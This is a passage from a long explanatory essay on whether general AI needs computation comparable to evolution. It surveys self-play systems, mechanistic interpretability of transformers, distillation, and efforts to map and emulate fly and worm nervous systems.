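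There is some evidence that what humans inherit from evolution helps them learn. Training Grok 4 used about 500 times the 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs by adulthood, yet people learn many things from far fewer examples than a language model needs. This is presumably partly because a child's brain comes with a good way of learning. Whatever evolution contributed to this must fit in the genome, which holds at most about 750 megabytes, too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 10^15 synapses. The inherited part may therefore be fairly compact, though it could still be hard to find.

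Culture is a much smaller part of the inheritance when measured by computation. Perhaps a hundred billion people have ever been born. Even if each had performed 10^24 FLOP of thinking, the total would be 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the evolution anchor, and most of that thinking left no written record. The rejoinder therefore depends mostly on the evolved brains that produced the text rather than on the effort of writing it.

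### Learning without human examples

Systems that learn without human examples can help test how much of this inheritance is necessary. The classic example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with the rules of chess and random parameters, played 44 million games against itself, and learned by gradient descent to predict good moves and likely winners. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it outperformed Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo Zero had learned Go in the same way. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had studied human games and defeated Lee Sedol.

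AlphaZero also counts against a strong form of the environment claim, at least for chess. It reached superhuman play in an environment consisting only of a board and an opponent that improved as it did. But chess is unusually convenient because the rules define a perfect simulation, games end quickly and the result is clear. People also designed AlphaZero's network and the search procedure it used to look ahead. Nothing it learned about chess would help it hold a conversation or plan a journey.

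In 2025, researchers began applying self-play to general reasoning. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) used one language model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes small programming problems, the student tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The teacher gets the most reward for problems the student solves only occasionally, and none for those it always or never solves, so the problems get harder as the student improves. The resulting model did better on average, across a set of coding and mathematics tests, than similar models trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people.

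The name *Absolute Zero* is somewhat misleading, because the model had been trained on human text and code before self-play. Self-play replaced only the human examples used in the final stage, so the model still had the inheritance that Karpathy describes. The method also relies on a computer to check the answers. *R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, instead treated the student's most common answer as correct, and those answers became less reliable as the problems got harder.

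Some systems that learned without human data are superhuman in narrow domains, but every system with broad abilities so far has depended on human data. This record therefore has not refuted a strict version of the search claim, which is that no method that starts without anything produced by evolution can reach general intelligence with much less computation than evolution used.

However, a builder who needs evolution's products doesn't need to rerun evolution, because that computation has already happened and anyone can use its results. A company that trains a model on human text pays for the chips, the electricity and perhaps the text, and its bill would be the same if evolution had taken 10^50 FLOP. The strict version limits only a builder who starts without anything that evolved, and no builder is in that position.

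The strict version would matter in practice if AGI depends on something that evolution produced but people have never written down. A plausible candidate is the brain's way of learning from few examples, which nobody understands well enough to describe. If AI systems can't learn it from text or experience, engineers will have to search for a substitute or find out how brains do it.

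## What taking apart trained networks shows

If engineers can work out the design of a finished system, they may be able to rebuild it without repeating the search that found it. Trained neural networks are the easiest systems to test this on, because researchers can read every number inside a network, change any of them and run it again. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained network performs, has produced nearly complete explanations of some very small networks but has explained only fragments of large ones.

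### Addition on a circle

The best-known success is a network that adds numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small one-layer transformer with about 227,000 parameters on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Transformers are the kind of network behind today's language models. At first the network memorised the training pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it also got nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

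Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to place each number on a circle, though nobody had programmed a method of addition into it. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point that has turned through the angle wa. Adding 1 to a moves the point k/113 of a full turn. Adding 113 brings it back to where it started, so numbers that differ by a multiple of 113 share the same point. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

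Adding two numbers now means adding two angles, and the network's middle layers do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then has to score every possible answer c from 0 to 112. Its final layers multiply the two results by cos(wc) and sin(wc) and add them together, which gives

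cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is k(a + b − c)/113 turns. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, this is a whole number only if 113 divides a + b − c. The only such c from 0 to 112 is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, which is the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. For 100 + 50 and k = 14, the right answer of 37 scores 1, and the wrong answer of 45 scores 0.998. Adding the other four frequencies widens the gap. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 in total, 45 scores about 1.4, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

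### Testing the explanation

A formula can match a network's answers without describing how the network gets them. Nanda and colleagues therefore removed parts of the network's computation and measured the loss, which was 2.4 × 10^−7 before the removals.

- Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.
- Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.
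- The explanation says that the output layer reads only ten signals from the neurons, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten signals raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability (4.73).
- A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Using this sum in place of the scores lowered the loss to 4.7 × 10^−8.

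The simplified description therefore does the task better than the network it describes, so the unexplained 5% seems to be mostly noise. This is strong evidence that training can build an orderly mechanism.

Engineers can also use the explanation to build new networks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) builds some of the known structure into the network before training, for example by making it treat a + b and b + a alike. The paper predicts that such networks will skip the long memorisation phase.

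But addition modulo 113 is an easy case, because a one-line program can do it. The researchers knew what the network computed, and the waves they found are a standard mathematical tool. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work. With general intelligence, nobody knows what the finished explanation should look like.

Multiplication modulo a prime shows how this can mislead researchers. Networks learn it as well as addition, but earlier analyses found a jumble of every frequency and suggested that the method was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the jumble came from using the wrong transform. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying powers means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which equals 1. If researchers first replace each number with its exponent, the same few clean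 waves appear as in addition, so the network, like the pattern of rule 90, is simpler than it first looked.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a different type of network, an image generator that learned to produce a picture of the answer. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that changing the training settings can lead to a different mechanism, although its title claims that a single abstract algorithm underlies all the mechanisms.

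### Tracing circuits in language models

Large language models are harder to take apart because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that these models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by replacing some of the model's neurons with a larger set of artificial units called features. They train the features to reproduce the neurons' combined output, with only a few features active at a time. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers then draw a graph of how the active features affect one another and the output on a particular prompt. When a model had to complete an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph showed separate paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics"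 and "Group" to their initials, which combined to produce "DAG".

In an 18-layer test model, the version with replaced neurons predicted the same next token (a word or part of one) as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or was more than 80% confident about. To study a single prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features missed, which makes the output match exactly but leaves the added part unexplained. They also discard the less important features, which typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by 20%. Even then, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

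The method also leaves out an important part of the model: attention, the process transformers use to move information between positions in the text. The graphs show what information moved but not why it moved. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models whose weights are public, so outside researchers can now check and extend this work.

### Training networks to be readable

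Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make networks easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks needed only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and attention copies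 this information to the end of the text.

One of these explanations predicted a mistake that the researchers had not yet seen. A model decided how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. A successful prediction is better evidence that researchers understand a network than a plausible label on a neuron.

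However, Gao and colleagues fully worked through only three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers expect that nobody will be able to train the most capable models this way, and they acknowledge that such models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

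*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, but that this isn't true of ordinary networks. This suggests that how a network is trained strongly affects how much of it people can understand.

### Changing a model's unspoken intermediate steps

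In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a method that works on much larger models. They take a word such as "spider" and find the change in the model's internal activity that would make it more likely to output that word, now or later. Averaging this change over a thousand texts gives them a pattern of activity associated with the word, which they can look for when the model is working on something else.

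In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A pattern for "spider" appeared in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, this kind of swap produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

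The researchers also found evidence that different processes use the same pattern. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when they doubled its strength.

These patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. Suppressing the strongest ones reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions and judging a text's sentiment. The patterns therefore seem to matter most for combining pieces of information, while much of the model's other processing does not use them.

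Gurnee and colleagues list several things they can't yet explain. Their method finds little in the first third of the layers, and they don't know whether this reflects the model or a limitation of the method. Some of the patterns make no sense to a human reader. The method can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present, but not how the model relates them or what causes a concept to appear. An engineer could use these findings to monitor or adjust Claude, but they are far from enough to build another Claude.

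### Turning networks into code

A stricter test of understanding is to turn a network into an ordinary program that does the same thing. Much of this work uses RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes two early systems from 2023. One, Tracr, converts RASP programs into transformers. The other trains transformers under constraints that let researchers convert them into readable programs.

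Later work extracts programs from networks trained more conventionally. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) took small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks and automatically extracted short programs from those that still worked on inputs longer than any in training. The method failed on the others, which may have relied on something more complicated than a short program.

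*Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a special "Discrete Transformer". On three toy tasks, such as adding the last two numbers in a sequence, one-layer networks with suitable components yielded working programs of 22 to 31 lines in all three training runs, while networks without attention yielded none. These programs are real designs that run without the network, but a programmer could have written them in minutes.

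More recently, language models have started writing networks directly. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 chose the weights of networks that play the video game Breakout well, with no training run. Astra set only 4% of its network's weights, and Opus set only 6%. Both models then translated Astra's network into Python code. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could not write a strong Breakout network, but it also translated Astra's into a program that matched the network in every game state.

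This shows that weights can be readable when they were derived from a plan, but not that anyone can read the weights of a trained network, which look very different. For example, a network trained by reinforcement learning to play Breakout used nearly all of its weights, and most of them were very small.

*WeightCode* (2026) uses a similar approach to add abilities to existing networks. A language model writes a program that measures a network, selects some of its units and changes their weights. The same program can then run on a separately trained network, where it works out the right changes for that network. The program stores a procedure for adding an ability rather than a list of numbers, but it still needs a trained network to start from.

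### Wolfram's case against general mechanisms

Stephen Wolfram doubts that most trained networks have a design to extract. In his essay on minimal models of machine learning, he argues that training finds some complicated computation that "just happens to achieve the right results" rather than building structured mechanisms. He attributes this to irreducibility, and expects that there will never be a general explanation of how trained networks work, and probably not of how brains work either.

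His evidence includes a conventional neural network with about 100 parameters, trained to compute a simple function with a few jumps. He plots the values inside it and can't identify a mechanism. He gets a similar result from a simpler network in which each neuron has at most two inputs, and from his rule arrays. These systems are far smaller than the network that adds modulo 113, so size alone doesn't determine whether people can understand a network.

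The task may matter more, because addition modulo 113 has so much mathematical structure that one short method covers every case. A function with a few arbitrary jumps has much less structure to find. Training matters too. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training and so penalises solutions that need large ones. Without this or some similar pressure, their networks only memorised the training examples. Nothing comparable pushed Wolfram's rule arrays towards simpler solutions.

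Wolfram's claim is also hard to test. He expects some "pockets" of reducibility in any irreducible system, so he could treat any successful explanation as a pocket and still count failures as evidence for his claim. A fairer test would measure how much of a network's behaviour the explained parts cover, and whether this share shrinks as networks get larger.

The results for small networks on well-defined tasks mostly favour the view that training builds mechanisms. The evidence from large language models is mixed. Researchers can identify intermediate steps in these models and change them with predictable effects, which Wolfram's description would not lead us to expect. Most of the models' internal activity remains unexplained, as he predicts, but research on networks trained to do modular multiplication shows that a network can have a simple mechanism that researchers' tools don't reveal.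 Nobody has explained enough of a large model to settle the dispute.

Even if Wolfram is right, that adds little support to the search claim, because ordinary training found these complicated computations with far less computation than evolution used, whether or not anyone understands them. Engineers would, however, lose the option of copying a design by understanding it.

### Copying without understanding

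Distillation could still copy a network's behaviour by training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and nobody needs to know how the teacher works.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It also released several smaller models, which it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same 32-billion-parameter starting model with reinforcement learning, the method it had used to train R1, the model scored only 47.0%.

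Distillation can also be very cheap. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost around $20 at $3 per chip-hour. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer. By comparison, DeepSeek put the cost of turning its base model into R1 at $294,000, plus about $5.6 million for the base model's final training run.

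But the $20 pays only for the last step. Alibaba had trained the starting model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Seven hours on an H100 provides at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 140,000 times less. Google had also paid to train the teacher. Without either of these models, the 1,000 examples would have been almost useless.

A student model can even pick up traits that nobody intended to teach. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, although the sequences never mentioned them. The preference transferred only when the student and teacher had started from the same or closely matched models.

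Distillation therefore offers a shortcut to reproducing an ability only after someone has built a capable teacher. The first AGI could have no AGI as its teacher, although it could learn from people, and training on human writing is already a loose form of distillation. When a student takes little computation to train, that is evidence that producing an ability for the first time can take far more computation than passing it on. We can infer little from it about how much computation the first success required.

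### A general system built from a design

Interpretability evidence would be much stronger if someone could take apart a trained system with broad abilities, write down its design, and build a new system from that description without training it. Copying the weights would not count, because that requires no understanding. The new system would also have to do well on tasks its builders had not examined, because otherwise they might only have listed the old system's answers.

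Nobody has done this. The explanation of modular addition is good enough to build from, but it covers only one operation. The Breakout networks needed no training run, but they play only one game, and their strategies came from language models that had already been through enormous training runs, not from the analysis of a trained player. The findings about Claude concern systems with broad abilities, but they describe only a small part of what happens inside those systems.

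The design of a general system may have no short description. A language model contains a vast number of facts and habits, and a complete account of them might be nearly as long as its list of weights. But engineers may need only the method by which the model combines them. If they could extract it, they could build it into a new network and train the rest, much as researchers are trying to do with the circle in modular addition. Such a network would still need training data, but perhaps far less computation than one that has to learn the method.

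## What taking apart brains shows

The human brain is the one undisputed example of general intelligence, and evolution has already produced it. Engineers could try to copy a brain closely enough that the copy works, or learn how it works and build something different on the same principles. Researchers have now mapped every neuron in a fruit fly's brain and built models that correctly predict some of its responses. But they can't yet reproduce the full behaviour of any animal, even a worm with 302 neurons.

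*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain by any means, whereas an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. AGI doesn't have to be a faithful copy of anyone, but emulation is the most direct way to copy a design that nobody understands.

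### What a connectome contains

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a substance that affects another. People made about three million corrections, which took an average of 79 seconds each and added up to 33 years of full-time work. The connectome also includes predictions of which substance each neuron releases, which suggest whether it excites or inhibits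 its neighbours.

The map is incomplete even as a wiring diagram. It leaves out electrical synapses, where current passes directly between neurons. Software detected about 130 million chemical synapses in the brain, but the team could attach only about 45% of the receiving ends to a finished neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues say the map still includes nearly all connections made of more than nine synapses.

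Other omissions matter more for running the map as a program. Electron microscope images reveal little about how strongly a synapse acts, how easily a neuron fires, or how chemicals drifting between neurons change how neurons behave. Researchers have to measure these properties separately, guess them, or find them by training a model.

### Predicting a fly's responses

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much they could predict from the wiring and the predicted neurotransmitters. They modelled 127,400 neurons, all with the same simple rule. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts, and if its voltage reaches −45 millivolts it fires and resets. The voltage *v* changes according to

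dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20 and dg/dt = −g / 5,

with time in milliseconds. Here *g* is the neuron's input. Whenever another neuron fires, *g* jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, upwards if the other neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. The value 0.275 was the only number that the team could adjust. With these settings, one spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses, so a neuron usually needs several inputs close together.

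The team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis (feeding tube). MN9 fired in every simulation with the real connection strengths but in only one of 100 with the strengths shuffled, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

Next, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did, so it was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. However, only 14 types triggered extension, so always predicting "no response" would have scored 87%. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, the model was right 91% of the time. Excluding this experiment, it was right 84% of the time.

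Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. It predicted that one group of taste neurons would inhibit feeding, and experiments confirmed this, although biologists had thought these neurons made food more attractive. It also predicted that certain neurons in the antennae would fail to activate a grooming neuron despite having 78 direct synapses onto it, and recordings from living flies confirmed this too.

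The errors mostly come from the model's simplifications. Model neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This may be why the model missed a cell type that seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also failed on a cell type that appears to work through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act at a distance.

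Wiring revealed less about how flies see motion. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. By assuming that neurons of the same type behave alike, they reduced the unknown properties to 734 numbers. They set these numbers by gradient descent, training the network to estimate motion in video clips without using any recordings from real neurons.

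The trained models correctly predicted whether a cell type responds more to brightening or to darkening for all 32 types where biologists know the answer. They also picked out the neurons known to detect the direction of motion. When the researchers chose the 734 numbers at random instead, the models still did well on brightness but poorly on direction.

This is a promising way to use evolution's results without repeating its search. The connectome left Lappalainen and colleagues only 734 numbers to find by gradient descent, instead of more than a million. But they also had to know roughly what the circuit was for. Nobody can specify the task of the brain areas involved in human reasoning as precisely as "estimate motion".

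### A brain model in a virtual body

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems said it had connected a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* adds that the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Shiu and colleagues had published the model earlier. The 95% figure matches their experiment on 106 cell types, while their overall result was 91%.

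Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. Its brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, but the brain model does not move the legs directly. A few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, of which a real fly has more than a thousand, set the virtual fly's speed and direction. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into steps.

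The team set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. Visual signals reach the brain model but barely influence what the fly does, and hunger and learning are largely missing. Eon Systems therefore warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone is enough to reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) showed that realistic movement can be misleading. The researchers connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly. Signals from the fly's joints went to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections, and a separate network learned to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The virtual fly walked like a real one, although worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

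All the learning took place in the added network, so the worm's wiring only had to provide varied enough signals. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, though they don't report testing one. Srinivas Turaga, who co-wrote the study of fly vision, makes a similar point about Eon's fly in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agrees in the same article that the fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

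This criticism mainly undermines the walking as evidence for the brain model. It is weaker against feeding and grooming, because Shiu and colleagues had tested the model's circuits for these behaviours in real flies. A more complete emulation would also replace the trained controllers with the fly's own movement circuits. Researchers can now start from a connectome of the fly's entire nervous system, which appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

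### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* suggests that a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate an animal. It has not been easy to emulate, even though it has only 302 neurons, which are nearly the same in every individual, and John White and colleagues published a map of their connections in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) updated the map, whose main gap was in the nerve cord along the worm's belly.

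Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring predicts the way signals travel between its neurons. In 113 worms, they activated neurons in the head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Only 6% of the pairs met their strict standard for a signal passing from one neuron to the other. Many directly connected pairs showed no response, and some pairs showed a strong response where a model based on the wiring predicted almost none.

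Overall, the model predicted response sizes less accurately than simply using the average response for every pair (its R² was below zero, where 1 is perfect). The fit improved when the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of each connection to match their data, but it remained poor.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also signal outside synapses. The wiring predicted responses somewhat better in mutant worms that couldn't release neuropeptides normally. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of neuropeptide signaling, based on which neurons produce each neuropeptide and which have receptors for it. These connections are dense, so a model without them misses much of how the worm's neurons communicate.

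Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the worm with simulated bodies now reproduce specific behaviours, and *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* presents a model that reproduces the activity of a core group of neurons involved in movement. But forty years after the first map, nobody has a model that behaves like the whole worm.

The fly and worm results may differ mostly because the tests were different. Shiu and colleagues mainly asked yes-or-no questions about a few well-studied circuits, while Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response across most pairs of neurons in the worm's head. A fly model might do as badly on the harder test. Connectomes help researchers trace particular pathways, but neither the fly results nor the worm results are evidence that a connectome alone is enough for an emulation.

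### Mouse and human brains

The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain would cost $7 billion, and the 86 billion in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Current methods may cost more than this, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated in shape, so people have to spend more time correcting the software's errors. New methods that label each neuron with its own combination of proteins could make this work much cheaper.

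Mapping a whole mouse brain would require about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of images, and a human brain is more than 2,000 times larger by volume. The largest comparable map so far, which the MICrONS consortium published in April 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, or about a five-hundredth of its brain.

Recording what the neurons do is even harder. Researchers have never recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In mice, they can record about a million neurons in the cortex, using a signal that is slower and less direct than spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect mapping to stay ahead of recording, so anyone emulating a mammal's brain would have to infer much of its neurons' behavior from their structure and chemistry.

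Memory, rather than arithmetic, might limit our ability to run the finished model. An H100 chip matches Cotra's estimate of the human brain's speed but has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing eight bytes for each of the brain's roughly 10^15 synapses would fill 100,000 of these chips, which would have to exchange signals constantly. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters, but with simplified neurons and without a real person's wiring.

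These are huge requirements, and nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. They are still modest compared with replaying evolution.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Many neuroscientists hope that larger datasets and better analysis will reveal how the brain processes information. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 chip used in early Apple and Atari computers. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. In a simulation of the chip, they could record or disable any of its 3,510 transistors.

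Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording similarly disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference when disabled, nearly half were needed for all three games, and some were needed for only one. Those needed for only one carried out simple operations that had nothing to do with any particular game, so a researcher who concluded that some were "*Donkey Kong* transistors" would be mistaken.

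The recordings were misleading too. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, much as a neuron in the visual system might respond to light, but these transistors had no special role in producing the image. The combined activity of regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings. One statistical method found patterns related to the chip's clock and to reading and writing memory, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they already knew how the chip worked. None of the methods revealed that the chip has separate parts for fetching instructions, storing numbers and doing arithmetic.

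Brains differ from microprocessors in ways that might limit the comparison. Neurons come in thousands of types and have far more inputs than transistors, and brains often keep working after damage that would stop a chip. Jonas and Kording accept these differences, but it would be surprising if methods that fail on a simple, fully recorded system worked much better on a complicated one.

A better reply is that "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used its methods too bluntly. It treated a whole video game as a single behaviour. A good experimenter would give the chip simple inputs and test specific hypotheses, as Shiu and colleagues did with the fly's taste neurons. This could well have revealed more, but it is harder to do for human reasoning because nobody knows the brain's equivalent of a single instruction.

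The study is less discouraging for people who want to copy a brain without understanding it. The simulation came from the Visual6502 project, whose members photographed the chip, traced its transistors and connections, and turned them into a program. The program was essentially an emulation built from a connectome, and it ran the games correctly. It worked because engineers know exactly what a transistor does and the photographs showed every connection that mattered. Neuroscientists don't yet know exactly what a neuron does, and they can't yet say that their images of brains show every connection that matters.

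### The 750-megabyte recipe

The genome might provide a shorter description of the brain than a connectome. One copy of the DNA sequence has three billion base pairs, and each pair takes two bits because it is one of four possibilities, so the sequence holds at most 750 megabytes. Much of it either concerns other organs or has no known function.

A list of a human brain's connections would be about six million times the size of the genome. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so recording the target of each of 10^15 synapses would take about 4.5 petabytes. DNA must instead contain rules for growing and adjusting connections, and experience supplies the rest of the information.

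Nobody can read the worm's wiring from its DNA, even though its genome has room to record that wiring more than a thousand times over. The genome holds about 25 megabytes, and a list of the worm's roughly 10,000 synapses would take only about 20 kilobytes, so capacity isn't the only issue. The human genome is only 30 times larger than the worm's, but the human brain has almost 300 million times as many neurons as the worm.

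The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi, Zador and colleagues imitated it with artificial networks. They gave each neuron in a large network a label of ones and zeros. A much smaller network, the "genome", calculated the strength of the connection between two neurons from their labels.

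For example, connecting each of 1,000 neurons to each of 1,000 others takes a million connection strengths. Ten binary digits are enough to label each neuron within its group, so a small network could take the labels of two neurons as its 20 inputs and output the strength of their connection. With 50 intermediate units, the network would need only about 1,100 parameters to generate all million strengths, but it couldn't produce every possible pattern of them.

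Shuvaev and colleagues compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude in this way. Before any further training, networks generated from the small "genomes" could perform almost as well as fully trained ones. On more complex problems, they also adapted better to new tasks. A compact set of inherited rules could therefore plausibly give a brain useful abilities at birth.

However, a short recipe can take a great deal of computation to find. In Bennett's terms, an object with a short description can still be deep. Shuvaev and colleagues found their recipe by training with gradient descent on tasks they had chosen, not by thinking of a short program. There are 2^(6 billion) possible DNA sequences as long as the human genome, and we can't tell from the length of the successful one how hard it was to find.

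We have the genome, but it works only inside a cell that already has the machinery to read it. As that cell divides, the new cells grow, move and signal to one another. Scientists have had the worm's full DNA sequence since 1998, and a complete record of its cell divisions for even longer, but they can't simulate its development from the genome alone.

Development may be computationally irreducible, but a simulation of it would need to cover the growth of one individual, not hundreds of millions of years of evolution. It could still be impractical if it had to track individual molecules. If engineers could discover which learning rules the genome builds into the brain, they could use those rules without simulating an embryo.

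### Is the brain too complex to model?

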